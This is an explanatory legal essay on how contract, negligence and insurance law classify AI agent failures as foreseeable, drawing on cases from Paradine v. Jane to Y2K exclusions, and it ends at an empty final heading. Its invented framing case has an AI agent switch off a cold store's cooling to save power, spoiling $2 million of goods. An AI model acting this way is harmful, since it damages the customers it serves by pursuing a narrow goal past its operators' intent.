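# How insurance markets and contract law classify AI failures as foreseeable or unforeseeable

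## What turns on calling an AI failure foreseeable

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes a loss, contract law, negligence law and insurance determine who pays. In all three, the answer depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen the loss. Lawyers call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the party's position would have expected harm of that kind. Courts have argued over the idea for centuries, mostly in cases about storms, fires and broken machinery. The question now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through their own actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Neither the company that builds an agent (the developer) nor the business that uses it (the deployer) can list in advance everything it will do, so after a loss one of them is likely to argue that nobody could have expected it. How far that argument helps depends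 on whether the dispute is over a contract, a negligence claim or an insurance policy.

### An invented case: the cold store

A maintenance firm pays a developer $60,000 a year for an AI agent that controls its customers' cooling systems. To save power, the agent switches off the cooling at one customer's cold store. Food worth $400,000 spoils, and the customer loses another $1.6 million in sales. The total damage is $2 million, about 33 times the agent's yearly price.

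The customer will try to recover the money from the firm, the firm will try to recover it from the developer, and all three will call their insurers. This raises four questions, and calling the failure "unforeseeable" has a different effect in each.

| Question | Legal idea | Whose foresight counts, and when | Effect of "unforeseeable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the failure excuse the firm from its contract? | Force majeure, impracticability, frustration | The parties', when they made the contract | May excuse performance |
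| Which losses must the firm pay for? | Remoteness | The parties', when they made the contract | Limits the damages |
| Was the firm or the developer negligent? | Negligence | A reasonable person's, when the firm or developer acted | Defeats the claim |
| Does an insurer pay? | Fortuity | The policyholder's, when it bought the policy or when it acted | Supports the claim that the loss was an accident, though a foreseeable loss can be one too |

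### Contract and negligence

The firm could try to escape the contract altogether by invoking a force majeure clause, which excuses or delays performance when listed events beyond a party's control occur. Without such a clause, it could argue impracticability or frustration, court-made rules that release a party when an event destroys an assumption on which the contract was made. The firm's case is weaker if the failure was foreseeable, because the parties could have included a term to cover it.

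If the firm has breached a contract that still binds it, the remoteness rule determines how much of the $2 million it owes. A party in breach is liable only for the kinds of loss that the parties could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. The rule comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided by the English Court of Exchequer in 1854. A mill in Gloucester had stopped because its crank shaft broke, and the owners paid the carrier Pickford & Co. £2 4s. to take the shaft to Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, so the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the owners sued for the lost profits.

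The judges held that a party in breach must pay for losses that arise in the usual course of things, and for losses that both sides would have contemplated because of special circumstances they both knew about. The lost profits met neither test. A miller might well own a spare shaft, and in the judges' view nobody had told the carrier that these millers' profits depended on this one. According to the account of the trial, the millers' servant did tell the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the judges left this out of their list of what the carrier knew. They also reasoned, in terms that apply well beyond mills, that a carrier who knows of an unusual risk can bargain for special terms before taking the job.

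So contract law may treat the spoiled food and the lost sales differently, depending on how much the firm knew about the customer's trade when they signed, and whether any cold store would lose four times the value of its stock in sales or something about this one was unusual.

The customer has no contract with the developer but may be able to sue it for negligence, which is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a close enough causal link to the harm, which American lawyers call proximate cause. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law* about personal injuries caused by AI agents, says that US courts apply foreseeability to all three, and that the main difficulty may come when developers argue that the particular chain of causes was too novel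 or obscure to foresee. The result then depends largely on how broadly the harm is described, because everyone in the trade knows that food spoils when the cooling stops, but far fewer people have met an agent that lets food spoil to lower the power bill.

### Why insurers pay for foreseeable losses

People insure against house fires because they are foreseeable. Insurance law uses its own test, fortuity, which requires that the loss be a matter of chance from the policyholder's point of view, neither intended nor certain.

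Courts on both sides of the Atlantic have refused to conclude that a loss falls outside a policy because it was foreseeable. Some writing on insurance, however, comes close to confusing fortuity with unforeseeability. *Construction and Application of Fortuitous Event Provision of All Risk Insurance* (2017), a lawyers' reference article, classes a loss as fortuitous if the parties could not reasonably have foreseen it when the insurer issued the policy. Property Insurance Coverage Law's *All Risk Fortuity Basics* gives the same formula but warns that no single simple definition may be possible. A loss that nobody could foresee was surely a matter of chance, so the formula is sound to that extent, but it does not follow that the policy excludes foreseeable losses.

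In *City of Johnstown New York v. Bankers Standard Insurance Company* (1989), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled on an insurance dispute over a leaking landfill. The US Environmental Protection Agency had written to the city in 1977 that sludge at its landfill was a potential hazard. In 1978 a state agency named the landfill as the most probable source of groundwater contamination. The city kept the landfill open and bought liability insurance that ran from 1983. When the state sued in 1987 over the clean-up, the insurers refused to defend the city, arguing that it had expected the damage.

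The judges disagreed, holding that the insurers could refuse cover only if the city had intended the damage or had known that it would flow directly and immediately from what it did. Neither warnings nor a decision to take a calculated risk met that test. The judges observed that if insurers could exclude every loss the insured might in some sense have expected, almost nobody would ever recover anything. The ruling settled only that the insurers had not yet shown they had no duty to defend the lawsuit, but New York judges still apply its reasoning. In *Century Indem. Co. v Brooklyn Union Gas Co* (2022), a trial-court decision of the New York Supreme Court about pollution from old gas plants, the judge refused the insurer's request to tell the jury that awareness of a "substantial probability" of damage would be enough to defeat the claim. On this reasoning, a deployer in New York would not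 lose its cover by continuing to use an agent after the supplier warned that it sometimes misbehaves.

Howard Bennett's *Fortuity in the law of marine insurance* discusses a 2004 English case about an electrical transformer damaged by heavy seas on its way to Malaysia. Repairs cost more than £1 million. Off south-west England, the ship had met about 27 hours of gale-force winds. Gales last that long there at that time of year roughly once every two and a half years. The judge found for the insurer, reasoning that a seaman would reasonably expect such weather and that the damage happened because the transformer was too weak for an ordinary voyage. Bennett thinks this was a mistake, because people buy insurance against losses that experience shows have a real chance of happening. On the judge's approach, cargo bound for New Orleans would not be covered against a hurricane as strong as one that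 had already hit the city.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Global Process Systems Inc and another v Syarikat Takaful Malaysia Berhad* (2011) was consistent with Bennett's view. An oil rig was crossing the ocean on a barge with its three 404-ton legs upright when all three broke off in weather that could reasonably have been contemplated. The court held that the insurer had to pay, reasoning that if foreseeable weather were not an insured risk, "all risks" insurance would cover only exceptional risks.

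The requirement of fortuity still excludes some claims. Bennett quotes an English judge, Lord Sumner, who said that insurance covers "a risk, not a certainty". Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Unknown of Known Losses* explains that New York's "known loss" rule stops people from insuring a loss they already know about, but not a known risk of loss. The ordinary results of the insured's own choices are not fortuitous either. Bennett describes shipowners who could not leave an Iranian port because they had not paid the port dues. The judge held that, for the period in which they were simply declining to pay, the detention was their own doing and the insurers owed nothing. That reasoning is hard to apply to the cold store, where the agent switched off the cooling on purpose and the firm had chosen to let it control the plant, but nobody at the firm meant any food to spoil.

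Liability insurance could hardly work if it covered only unforeseeable harm. The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, describes it as insurance for the risk that the insured will be found liable. In negligence, nobody is liable for unforeseeable harm, so a policy limited to such harm would cover almost no negligence. If the maintenance firm persuades a court that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, it may owe the customer nothing in negligence, and its liability insurer may have to pay only the firm's legal costs.

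### How a policy works

An insurance policy is a contract, and most disputes over it start with its wording. A named-peril policy covers only the listed causes of loss, or perils. The basic form described in the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commercial property insurance guide* usually covers fire, windstorms, hail, lightning, explosions, smoke, vandalism and similar perils. An all-risk policy covers any fortuitous loss that it does not exclude. An exclusion is wording that removes a peril or a kind of loss from cover. Insurers change their standard wording by attaching a separate form, called an endorsement, which prevails where the two conflict.

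The choice between a named-perils policy and an all-risk policy also determines who has to prove what. The Nevada Risk Management Division's *Insurance and Indemnification Requirements* (2007) states the usual rule that the insured must prove a listed peril caused the loss under a named-perils policy, while the insurer must prove an exclusion applies under an all-risk policy. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Third Circuit Finds Insured Has Burden of Proving Fortuity Under Yacht Policy* reports that several federal appeals courts first require the insured to show that the loss was fortuitous, even under an all-risk policy.

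English law, at least, does not require the insured to show exactly how the accident happened. Bennett recounts a case that reached the House of Lords in 1921, in which the insurer had to pay for bales of wool that got wet in transit, although no evidence established the precise cause. This could matter a good deal with AI agents, because it is often hard to reconstruct why an agent did what it did. A business with a named-peril policy would have to identify the cause and show that the policy lists it.

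If an exclusion has an exception, the insured must prove that the exception applies. In *Platek v Town of Hamburg* (2015), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a water main burst beside a house and flooded the finished basement. The policy excluded damage by water below the surface of the ground, whatever its source, but restored cover for sudden loss caused by an explosion "resulting from" such water. The owners' engineer said that the main had exploded, and two lower courts sided with the owners. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against them. It held that the exception applied only to a new loss that followed the water damage, such as a fire in a soaked appliance, and that the owners had shown no such loss. They lost a claim worth $110,000, and the decision did not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the burst. An insurer with a clear exclusion does not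 have to argue about foreseeability, which is part of the appeal of the AI exclusions that insurers have begun to write.

### Which policies the cold store's loss might reach

A business usually buys its policies through a broker, who works for the customer but earns a commission from the insurer. The insurer collects the premium and promises to pay claims, and it often passes part of the risk on to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. In one common arrangement, the insurer pays claims up to a set amount and the reinsurer pays anything above that. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, calls this excess of loss. Because the reinsurer may have to pay part of the claims, it has its own interest in which risks the insurer accepts.

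The customer in the invented case would probably turn first to its commercial property policy. If that policy names its perils, a computer shutting down machinery to save power is unlikely to be among them. Business interruption cover pays for lost income, but the NAIC defines it as income lost through property damage to a business facility, and it is unclear whether spoiled food counts as such damage. Equipment breakdown cover is for machinery that fails, and here the machinery stopped on the agent's command.

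The firm would look to its liability policies. The commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard American business policy for injury to others and damage to their property. Insurers have sold it since 1940, and the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an industry body that drafts standard forms, has written most versions since 1973, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025). ISO's form (2006) excludes damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", the test that the Johnstown insurers failed to meet. CGL policies also commonly exclude professional services and damage to other people's property in the insured's care, custody or control. The developer may well also hold an errors and omissions (E&O) policy, which covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in a professional or technical service. Cyber policies mainly cover data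 breaches, intrusions and online fraud, and this failure involved no break-in.

The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* observes that insurers usually decide which policy responds by the legal nature of the claim, not the technology behind it. The way the customer's lawyers frame the lawsuit could therefore decide which insurer has to respond. A claim for spoiled goods points towards general liability cover, while a claim about a badly run technical service points towards errors and omissions cover. Each of the company's insurers would then have a reason to argue that the other insurer or the developer should bear the loss, or that there was no accident because the company had handed its customers' cooling to an agent.

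## Acts of God and excused performance, from 1647 to the present

The maintenance firm in the invented case would owe nothing only if it could show that the agent's failure released it from its contract. English judges at first refused almost every excuse of that sort, but they later made exceptions. Some of these depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the event, and others on whether people caused it or which party had taken the risk.

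### The absolute promise

In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a landlord sued in the King's Bench for three years' unpaid rent. The tenant answered that Prince Rupert's army had driven him off the land in July 1642 and kept him off until March 1646, so he had earned nothing from it. The court ruled for the landlord, distinguishing duties that the law imposes from duties that people take on by contract. If a storm destroys a house, the law excuses the tenant from the general duty to preserve it. But a tenant who has promised to repair the house must do so even if lightning burned it down, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". The judges added that because a tenant keeps any windfall from the land, he should also bear accidental losses.

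In 1647 this reasoning applied even to events that nobody could have predicted, so it did not matter whether the tenant had foreseen Prince Rupert's invasion. He could have asked for a general exception for war without imagining any particular invasion. The argument came to be about foresight when later judges used almost the same words to refuse an excuse for foreseeable events.

The rule still applied in 1869, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *The Harriman*. A ship had been hired to carry supplies to South American waters, where the Spanish fleet needed coal for its war with Chile and Peru. During the voyage, it emerged that changes in the fighting had made the trip pointless. The court enforced the contract anyway, because its terms were absolute and made no provision for such an event.

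### Carriers and the human hand

The law itself required common carriers, the businesses that carry goods for anyone who pays, to make good any loss, even if they were not at fault, unless an act of God or the king's enemies had caused it. Judges therefore had to decide what counted as an act of God.

In *Forward v Pittard* (1785), a fire that started elsewhere spread to where a carrier was keeping a customer's hops and burned them. The carrier had not been careless but still had to pay. Lord Mansfield, the judge, limited the excuse to accidents that "could not happen by the intervention of man", such as storms and lightning. *Ewart v. Street*, an 1831 decision of the Court of Appeals of South Carolina, quotes him and gives his reason, which was that a presumption against the carrier spared courts from investigating "circumstances impossible to be unravelled". The owner of lost goods could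 not find out what had happened on the road. A treatise chapter, *Impossibility As Affecting Obligation Not Assumed By Voluntary Agreement*, attributes the rule to a fear that carriers would conspire with thieves.

In the South Carolina case, a ship settled on the sloping bottom of a dock and sprang a leak. The judges thought the evidence might well have shown no neglect by the master, and other ships had used the dock without harm. But the carrier lost because the slope was known and somebody could have foreseen its effect. An American judgment quoted in *Common Carriers* went further and made the carrier responsible for any loss that resulted from "human means", however prudent the carrier had been. Under that approach, *The Merchants' Despatch Company v. Robert P. Smith et al*, an Illinois appeal, held a carrier liable for goods lost in the great Chicago fire. *The Law regarding Common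 Carriers* records that an Act passed in 1786, the year after *Forward*, had already freed shipowners in Britain from liability for fire.

In *Hays v. Kennedy* (1862), a steamboat sank on the Ohio River after another boat carelessly ran into it, and the owners of the cargo sued the carrier whose boat sank. Chief Justice Lowrie of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania traced "act of God" back to a report of 1581, where it referred to a man's death, and argued that it had long meant any accident that proper care could not avoid. He thought Lord Mansfield was wrong to exclude accidents involving human agency, because people have a hand in every shipwreck. They choose the route and make the masts, and ships between England and America met icebergs because their captains sailed so far north. However, Lowrie preferred to decide the case on a narrower ground. The shipping contract excused "unavoidable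 dangers of the river navigation", and he read those words as protecting a carrier that had done everything the law usually demands.

English judges kept the human-agency test but relaxed the standard of care. In *Nugent v Smith* (1876), the Court of Appeal excused a carrier after a mare died on a sea voyage from London to Aberdeen, partly from rough weather and partly from her own panicked struggling. Lord Hobhouse restated the test in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). The defendant must show that natural causes produced the accident directly and exclusively, without human intervention, and that no amount of foresight and care "reasonably to be expected of him" could have prevented it. The word "reasonably" limits the second requirement, since unlimited money and caution could prevent almost any loss. The first requirement is still strict,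 and a software failure cannot meet it, however surprising, because people wrote the software and chose to run it.

### Two floods with opposite results

*Nichols v Marsland* (1876) and *Greenock Corporation v Caledonian Railway* (1917) both arose from exceptional rain. Mrs Marsland owned a chain of ornamental lakes that had done no damage for many years. On 18 June 1872 they overflowed, the dams gave way, and the water carried off the county's bridges downstream. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), anyone who keeps something dangerous on their land must pay for the damage if it escapes, even if they were not negligent. The jury found that Mrs Marsland had not been negligent and that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood. The Court of Appeal treated this as a finding that the escape was an act of God, which excused her. Lord Justice Mellish said she might have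 lost if the flood had been no greater than earlier ones.

The town corporation of Greenock, a Scottish port, buried a stream in a culvert in 1908 to make a playground, and built a paddling pool at its mouth. The culvert flooded in 1909. In August 1912, after more than an hour of very heavy rain, water that the old channel would have carried away ran down the road. The House of Lords held the corporation liable. According to the report of the companion appeal, *Glasgow and South-Western Railway v Greenock Corporation*, the water brought down a railway's retaining wall and swept away a garage. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Finlay, said that anyone who alters a stream must provide for "even extraordinary rainfall".

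The facts partly explain the difference. Mrs Marsland's lakes had a long safe record, while Greenock's culvert, which the town had put in place of a natural channel, had flooded within about a year. But the judges also described the rain at different levels of detail. The court in *Nichols* asked whether anyone could have anticipated a flood greater than all those before it. Lord Finlay began by observing that extraordinarily violent floods are likely from time to time, though nobody knows when. Under that description, almost no flood is unforeseeable. The choice between a broad and a narrow description of the harm, which could decide a negligence claim over the cold store, was already deciding cases about rain. Greenock's alteration of the stream also mattered. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judge v. The Town of Liverpool*, a dispute over a flooded cellar in Nova Scotia, the lower courts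 had found for the town because its stand-pipe in the drain had not contributed to the overflow.

### Whether better forecasts leave fewer acts of God

The weather cases only partly support the view that better forecasting should leave fewer acts of God, if these are events that nobody could anticipate. One reason is that courts do not expect everyone to know what scientists know. In *Blyth v Birmingham* (1856), a severe frost damaged a water company's fire plug and water flooded a house. When a judge asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident, counsel replied, "A scientific man could have foreseen it." The company won because the court measured it against a reasonable man who prepares for ordinary winters. In the King's Bench's *Garratt v. Pickfords & Hay's Wharf Shipping & Forwarding Company, Ltd* (1928), floodwater ruined a consignment of Ryvita crispbread in a warehouse. The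 judge found that the storage was suitably dry and that the risk was not reasonably to be expected, even though the warehouse was beside a river, an obvious place for a flood.

Courts have rejected the act of God defence in some later cases where the weather was predictable. US hazardous-waste law limits the defence to unanticipated grave natural disasters that due care could not have avoided. In *United States v Stringfellow* (1987), a federal judge in California rejected it for heavy rain at an acid-waste site, because such rain was normal for the climate and better drainage would have prevented the harm. In *United States v M/V Santa Clara I* (1995), the defence failed for a ship that lost containers of arsenic trioxide overboard in a winter storm off New Jersey, because forecasters had predicted the storm.

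Courts can still excuse a loss when the storm that caused it was forecast. Forecasters tracked Hurricane Donna for days before it reached New York in September 1960, but in *Mamiye Brothers v Barber Steamship Lines* (1966) the Second Circuit refused to hold anyone liable for cargo soaked on the piers, where the tide had risen above earlier records. A storm warning does little to help someone who has no reason to expect such a high tide, or no time to move the goods.

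Better warnings matter most where a defendant had a chance to avoid the danger. In the nineteenth century, American courts disagreed about whether an act of God excused a carrier whose earlier negligence had exposed goods to it. In *Memphis & Charleston Railroad v Reeves*, a flood destroyed goods on a railway, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the carrier's earlier negligence did not count if it was only a remote cause. In *Lewis Wald v. Pittsburg, Cincinnati, Chicago and St. Louis R. R. Co* (1896), an Illinois court accepted that an unprecedented flood was an act of God but refused to excuse a carrier whose earlier negligence had put the baggage in its path. Each improvement in forecasting gives claimants more decisions to call negligent under the Illinois rule, but makes less difference under the Supreme Court's.

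Climate change makes past weather a less reliable guide to which events are foreseeable. Lord Justice Mellish asked whether a flood had exceeded earlier ones, but engineers can now expect a flood larger than any before it. Claimants have begun to rely on such expectations. In a suit over ExxonMobil's oil terminal at Everett, Massachusetts, an environmental group argued that the company should have prepared the site for rising seas and stronger storms. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the group could sue over harm expected in the near future, but not over harm expected much later in the century.

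### From impossible to impracticable

Courts eventually relaxed the rule in *Paradine* for contracts as well. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), concert promoters had agreed in May 1861 to hire the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall in London for four concerts (the agreement's opening terms appear in Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach*). An accidental fire destroyed the hall on 11 June, six days before the first concert, and the promoters sued for their wasted expenses. Mr Justice Blackburn accepted that an absolute promise binds, but he held that this promise was conditional. Both sides must have known from the start that the concerts could not take place without the hall, and neither had guaranteed that it would survive. The law therefore implied a condition excusing both sides if the hall perished before any breach and without the fault of the party that had to supply it.

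A fire thus excused the owners of a music hall, though it would not have excused a carrier. The judges reasoned that the contract depended on the hall and that neither party had taken the risk of losing it. They did not ask whether a fire was foreseeable, although anyone who hired out a building lit by gas could have foreseen one.

In *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick Kerr Co* (1918), counsel before the House of Lords tried to sort the later cases into classes, starting with the destruction of a specific thing and moving on to changes in the law. By then the doctrine covered more than physical destruction. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal had excused a man who hired rooms in Pall Mall to watch a coronation procession, after the king's illness postponed it. English judges later stopped relying on the fiction that the parties had silently agreed to such an excuse. Since *Davis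 Contractors v Fareham* (1956), they have asked whether events have made the obligation radically different from the one the parties undertook.

American courts began to consider the cost of performance. The D.C. Circuit's *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966) concerned the SS *Christos*, which the US government had hired to carry wheat from a port on the Gulf of Mexico to Iran. Egypt had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956, and the parties signed the contract that October, during the crisis. The canal closed during the voyage, so the ship went round the Cape of Good Hope. Its operator claimed about $44,000 for the diversion, beyond the contract price of about $306,000.

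Judge J. Skelly Wright would excuse performance only if something unexpected had happened, neither agreement nor custom had placed the risk on one party, and performance had become possible only at excessive and unreasonable cost. Watson (2026), in *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy*, notes that the operator met the first requirement. It lost because an extra cost of about 14% did not make the voyage impracticable. Wright also thought a shipping company was at least as able as the government to insure against the hazards of war.

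He did not treat the crisis as defeating the claim. He wrote that people who see a risk do not always manage to write a term about it, so recognising a risk does not prove that either side accepted it. English law is similar. In *The Eugenia* (1964), which also arose from the closing of the canal, Lord Denning said that a foreseen event can still frustrate a contract, though he found no frustration on the facts.

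Two American texts now state the general rule. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs sales of goods in every state except Louisiana. Section 261 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, covers contracts generally, including those for services, but binds courts only where they adopt it. France's rule has been in article 1218 of its Civil Code since 2016. These rules differ mainly in how they treat foreseeable events.

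| Rule | What the party must show | If the event was foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| UCC section 2-615 (sellers) | An event occurred whose absence was a basic assumption of the contract; it made performance as agreed impracticable; the seller had not accepted a greater obligation, told its buyers in time, and shared out what it could still supply | The text is silent, but the official comments speak of unforeseen events |
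| Restatement section 261 | The event came after the contract; its absence was a basic assumption; it made performance impracticable; the party was not at fault; neither the wording nor the circumstances point the other way | The excuse may still apply |
| English frustration | The event came after the contract; it made performance impossible, illegal or radically different; the party was not at fault; the contract did not already deal with it | The excuse is harder to establish but may still apply |
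| French article 1218 | The event was beyond the party's control; the party could not reasonably have foreseen it when contracting; appropriate measures could not avoid its effects; it prevented performance | The excuse fails |

The American rules depend mainly on the idea of a "basic assumption," which is imprecise. People who hire out a music hall assume that it will not burn down, even though they know that halls sometimes do. Under the official comments on the UCC, however, the parties get no relief if they had enough warning of an event to count it among the ordinary risks of the business.

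*Force Majeure in French Law* describes force majeure as central to both contractual liability and liability for wrongs in France, whereas in common-law countries it exists only if the parties write it into their contract. A French business can therefore claim the excuse without a clause, but it must show that the event was not reasonably foreseeable when it signed. A temporary obstacle normally suspends the obligation, and a permanent one ends the contract. Even so, in 2022 France's highest civil court ruled against shopkeepers who had refused to pay rent for the Covid lockdowns, which left them in a position similar to that of Paradine's tenant.

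### When the parties write their own clause

In England and the United States, most businesses rely on a force majeure clause. Judges look mainly at the clause's wording, and small differences can be expensive. In the Dick Kerr case, the wartime government ordered builders to stop work on a reservoir. Their contract allowed extra time for delay, however it arose, but the House of Lords decided that those broad words did not cover such a long and drastic interruption, and that the contract had ended. The Supreme Court of Canada also read an excuse narrowly in a case where a shipping company had made its bookings conditional on the continuance of its service, and then its new ships were late. The judges held that the condition covered the complete end of the service, not a temporary gap.

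Courts have sometimes excused sellers. In *Tennants (Lancashire) Ltd v. C. S. Wilson & Co., Ltd* (1917), the House of Lords considered a contract for a chemical that had become scarce after war cut off German supplies. The contract let the seller suspend deliveries if events beyond its control "hindered" them. A price rise alone would not have excused the seller, but the shortage did, even though the seller could still have found some of the chemical.

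Courts disagree on whether a force majeure clause covers an event that the parties could have foreseen. In the Texas case *TEC Olmos v ConocoPhillips* (2018), TEC Olmos had promised to drill a test well by a deadline or pay $500,000. It missed the deadline after the price of oil fell and its financing collapsed. The clause listed events such as fires and storms and ended with any other cause beyond the party's reasonable control. Two of the three judges held that this last phrase covered only unforeseeable events, and that a fall in the price of oil was foreseeable. They would not have required the listed events to be unforeseeable. The third judge objected that the parties had required only that a cause be beyond their reasonable control, and that the court should not add a second condition.

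The dissent's reading of the words seems better, though the majority's worry is understandable, because a phrase covering everything outside a party's control could excuse that party from an ordinary bad bargain. The law is clearer for events the contract lists. In *Eastern Air Lines v McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a manufacturer had delivered airliners late because military orders for the Vietnam War took priority, and its contract named government priorities as an excuse. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, refused to require that listed events be unforeseeable.

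Courts disagreed about whether the Covid-19 pandemic excused performance. In *JN Contemporary Art v Phillips Auctioneers* (2022), an auction house had guaranteed a seller $5 million for a painting and withdrew the guarantee when the pandemic stopped its spring sale. The contract's force majeure clause listed natural disasters but not disease. The Second Circuit excused Phillips because it considered a pandemic the same sort of large-scale disruption as the listed events. In 2021, a Massachusetts judge excused the coffee chain Caffé Nero from rent for the months when the state banned indoor dining. In *Gap v Ponte Gadea*, decided the same year, a federal judge in Manhattan held the clothing chain Gap to the rent on its closed stores, partly because a clause about government controls in public emergencies showed that the parties had considered that risk. A force majeure clause can therefore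 hurt the party relying on it if a judge treats it as evidence that the event was foreseeable.

A clause may also require a party to try to overcome the obstacle. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), MUR had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for payment in US dollars. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which threatened to delay dollar payments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any extra cost. MUR refused and suspended the contract under a clause that applied only if "reasonable endeavours" could not overcome the problem. The UK Supreme Court sided with MUR, reasoning that a party does not have to accept a substitute for what the contract promised, even a harmless one, unless the contract clearly requires it. On this basis, a customer entitled to an automated service might refuse a manual replacement, depending largely on how the contract described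 the service.

### The tenant who could not buy insurance

In *Kel Kim v Central Markets* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals considered a tenant that could not buy all the liability insurance its lease required. Kel Kim had leased an empty supermarket in 1980 and turned it into a roller-skating rink. The lease required coverage of $500,000 per person and $1 million per accident. When insurers pulled back from this kind of business in the mid-1980s, Kel Kim's insurer declined to renew, and for a time nobody would sell it the full amount. The landlord moved to end the lease.

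Kel Kim argued that compliance had become impossible and pointed to a clause that excused failures from labour disputes, war, bad weather and "other similar causes" beyond its control. It lost on both arguments. Under New York law, impossibility excused performance only if an event had destroyed the subject of the contract or the means of performing it, and if nobody could have foreseen the event or guarded against it in the contract. The judges thought the parties could have anticipated trouble finding insurance. They also read the listed events as interruptions to the day-to-day running of the rink, whereas the insurance protected the landlord against claims by injured skaters.

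This precedent is worrying for a business whose customer contracts require insurance. Insurers can withdraw a type of cover from a whole industry at once, as some have started to do with AI, and the business may then be in breach even though it has changed nothing and no accident has happened. Its contracts need a term that deals with the withdrawal of cover.

### What a party that is not excused has to pay

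A party with no excuse for failing to perform owes damages, within the limits set by *Hadley v. Baxendale*, a case about the late delivery of a crank shaft. The judges left open how likely a loss had to be to count as one the parties would have contemplated.

In *The Heron II* (1967), a ship carrying sugar to Basra arrived nine days late, after the price had fallen, and the House of Lords held the shipowner liable for the drop. Lord Reid said that the loss must have appeared "not unlikely" when the parties made the contract, by which he meant a chance that might be well below even but not very small. In negligence, he added, a defendant may be liable for a foreseeable type of harm even if it was very unlikely. A loss foreseeable enough for a negligence claim may therefore be too unlikely for a contract claim. The rules differ because a contracting party can warn the other side of unusual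 losses in advance, an opportunity that a stranger doesn't have.

Foreseeability can also increase what a party owes. In the House of Lords case *Monarch Steamship v Karlshamns Oljefabriker* (1948), a British ship was carrying soya beans to Sweden in 1939. She was unfit for the voyage, and the resulting delays meant she was still at sea when war broke out. The Admiralty ordered her to Glasgow, and the owners of the beans had to pay neutral ships to take them on to Sweden. The shipowner blamed the war, but the Lords held it liable for the cost of the neutral ships because a reasonable shipowner in 1939 would have foreseen that delay might expose the voyage to war.

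### When the computer breaks down

Banking cases gave American courts an early chance to apply these ideas to computers. A bank that receives a cheque drawn on one of its accounts usually has until midnight on the next banking day to decide whether to pay it. If the bank misses the deadline, it may have to pay the full amount even if the account is empty. The UCC excuses delay caused by emergency conditions or other circumstances beyond the bank's control if the bank uses "such diligence as the circumstances require".

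*Port City State Bank v American National Bank* (1973) arose from a computer failure on the morning of 1 December 1969, the day American National, in Lawton, Oklahoma, switched from manual bookkeeping to a computer. Staff turned to a backup computer elsewhere, but the bank returned bad cheques too late and Port City sued for the money. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, upheld the trial judge's decision to excuse the bank. Under the banking rule, the bank had to show that the breakdown was beyond its control and that it had responded diligently. It did not have to prove that the failure was unforeseeable, which would have been harder because a new computer failing on its first day is easy to imagine.

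A Kentucky bank made a similar excuse and lost in *Blake v Woodford Bank & Trust* (1977). It blamed a rush of cheques around Christmas, short breakdowns of its bookkeeping machines and an absent employee. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that a bank should expect a Christmas rush, and it was not persuaded that the bank had done what was needed to meet the deadline. The Montana Supreme Court had also ruled against a bank in *Sun River Cattle v Miners Bank* (1974), where an armoured car carrying cheques for processing broke down and a computer then malfunctioned. The court found that the bank had not shown enough diligence.

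These cases concern one statutory deadline, so they do not establish computer failure as a general excuse. But they suggest that after a breakdown like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update stopped computers around the world, it would matter whether the business had a backup, how soon staff turned to it, and whether they kept trying to meet the deadline by hand.

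## How insurers came to exclude cyber losses, 1998 to 2023

Insurers first prepared for large-scale computer failure in the late 1990s, when the failure was expected on a known date. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers might read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent more than $250 billion worldwide on the problem. The feared catastrophe did not happen, perhaps partly because of the repairs.

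### Exclusions for a failure with a known date

Insurers began excluding year-2000 losses before claims arrived. By early 1998, ISO had filed four optional year-2000 endorsements for general liability policies (Kowatch, 1998, *ISO Form & Endorsement Changes*). One of these, ISO's *Exclusion* (1997), removed cover for injury and damage caused by a business's products or finished work when the harm arose "directly or indirectly" from a computer's inability to recognise the year 2000. It applied to anybody's computer, to any product or service that relied on one, and to advice or testing meant to find the fault. ISO also wrote an endorsement for commercial property policies. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin*, most state insurance departments approved it, although it excluded losses from date failures in other people's computers as well as the policyholder's own.

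Some state regulators resisted the Year 2000 exclusions. In August 1998, the Texas Department of Insurance announced in *Year 2000 Coverage and Endorsements* (1998) that it would not approve liability exclusions for blanket use. Insurers had to identify the exposure that justified an exclusion and advise policyholders on preventing losses. Texas did not accept ISO's property endorsement at all. Kansas went further the next month, when the Kansas Insurance Department's *Year 2000 Exclusion Endorsements* (1998) told insurers not to use the exclusions against a business that had shown its systems were ready. It also urged insurers to sell limited cover back for a reasonable extra premium, and warned of legislation if too many people could not buy it.

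The Kansas rule gave businesses a reason to repair their computers, because those that showed they had done so could keep their coverage. The rule was practical because there was one known fault and a way to test for it. A regulator would find it harder to write the same rule for AI agents.

### Who paid for the repairs

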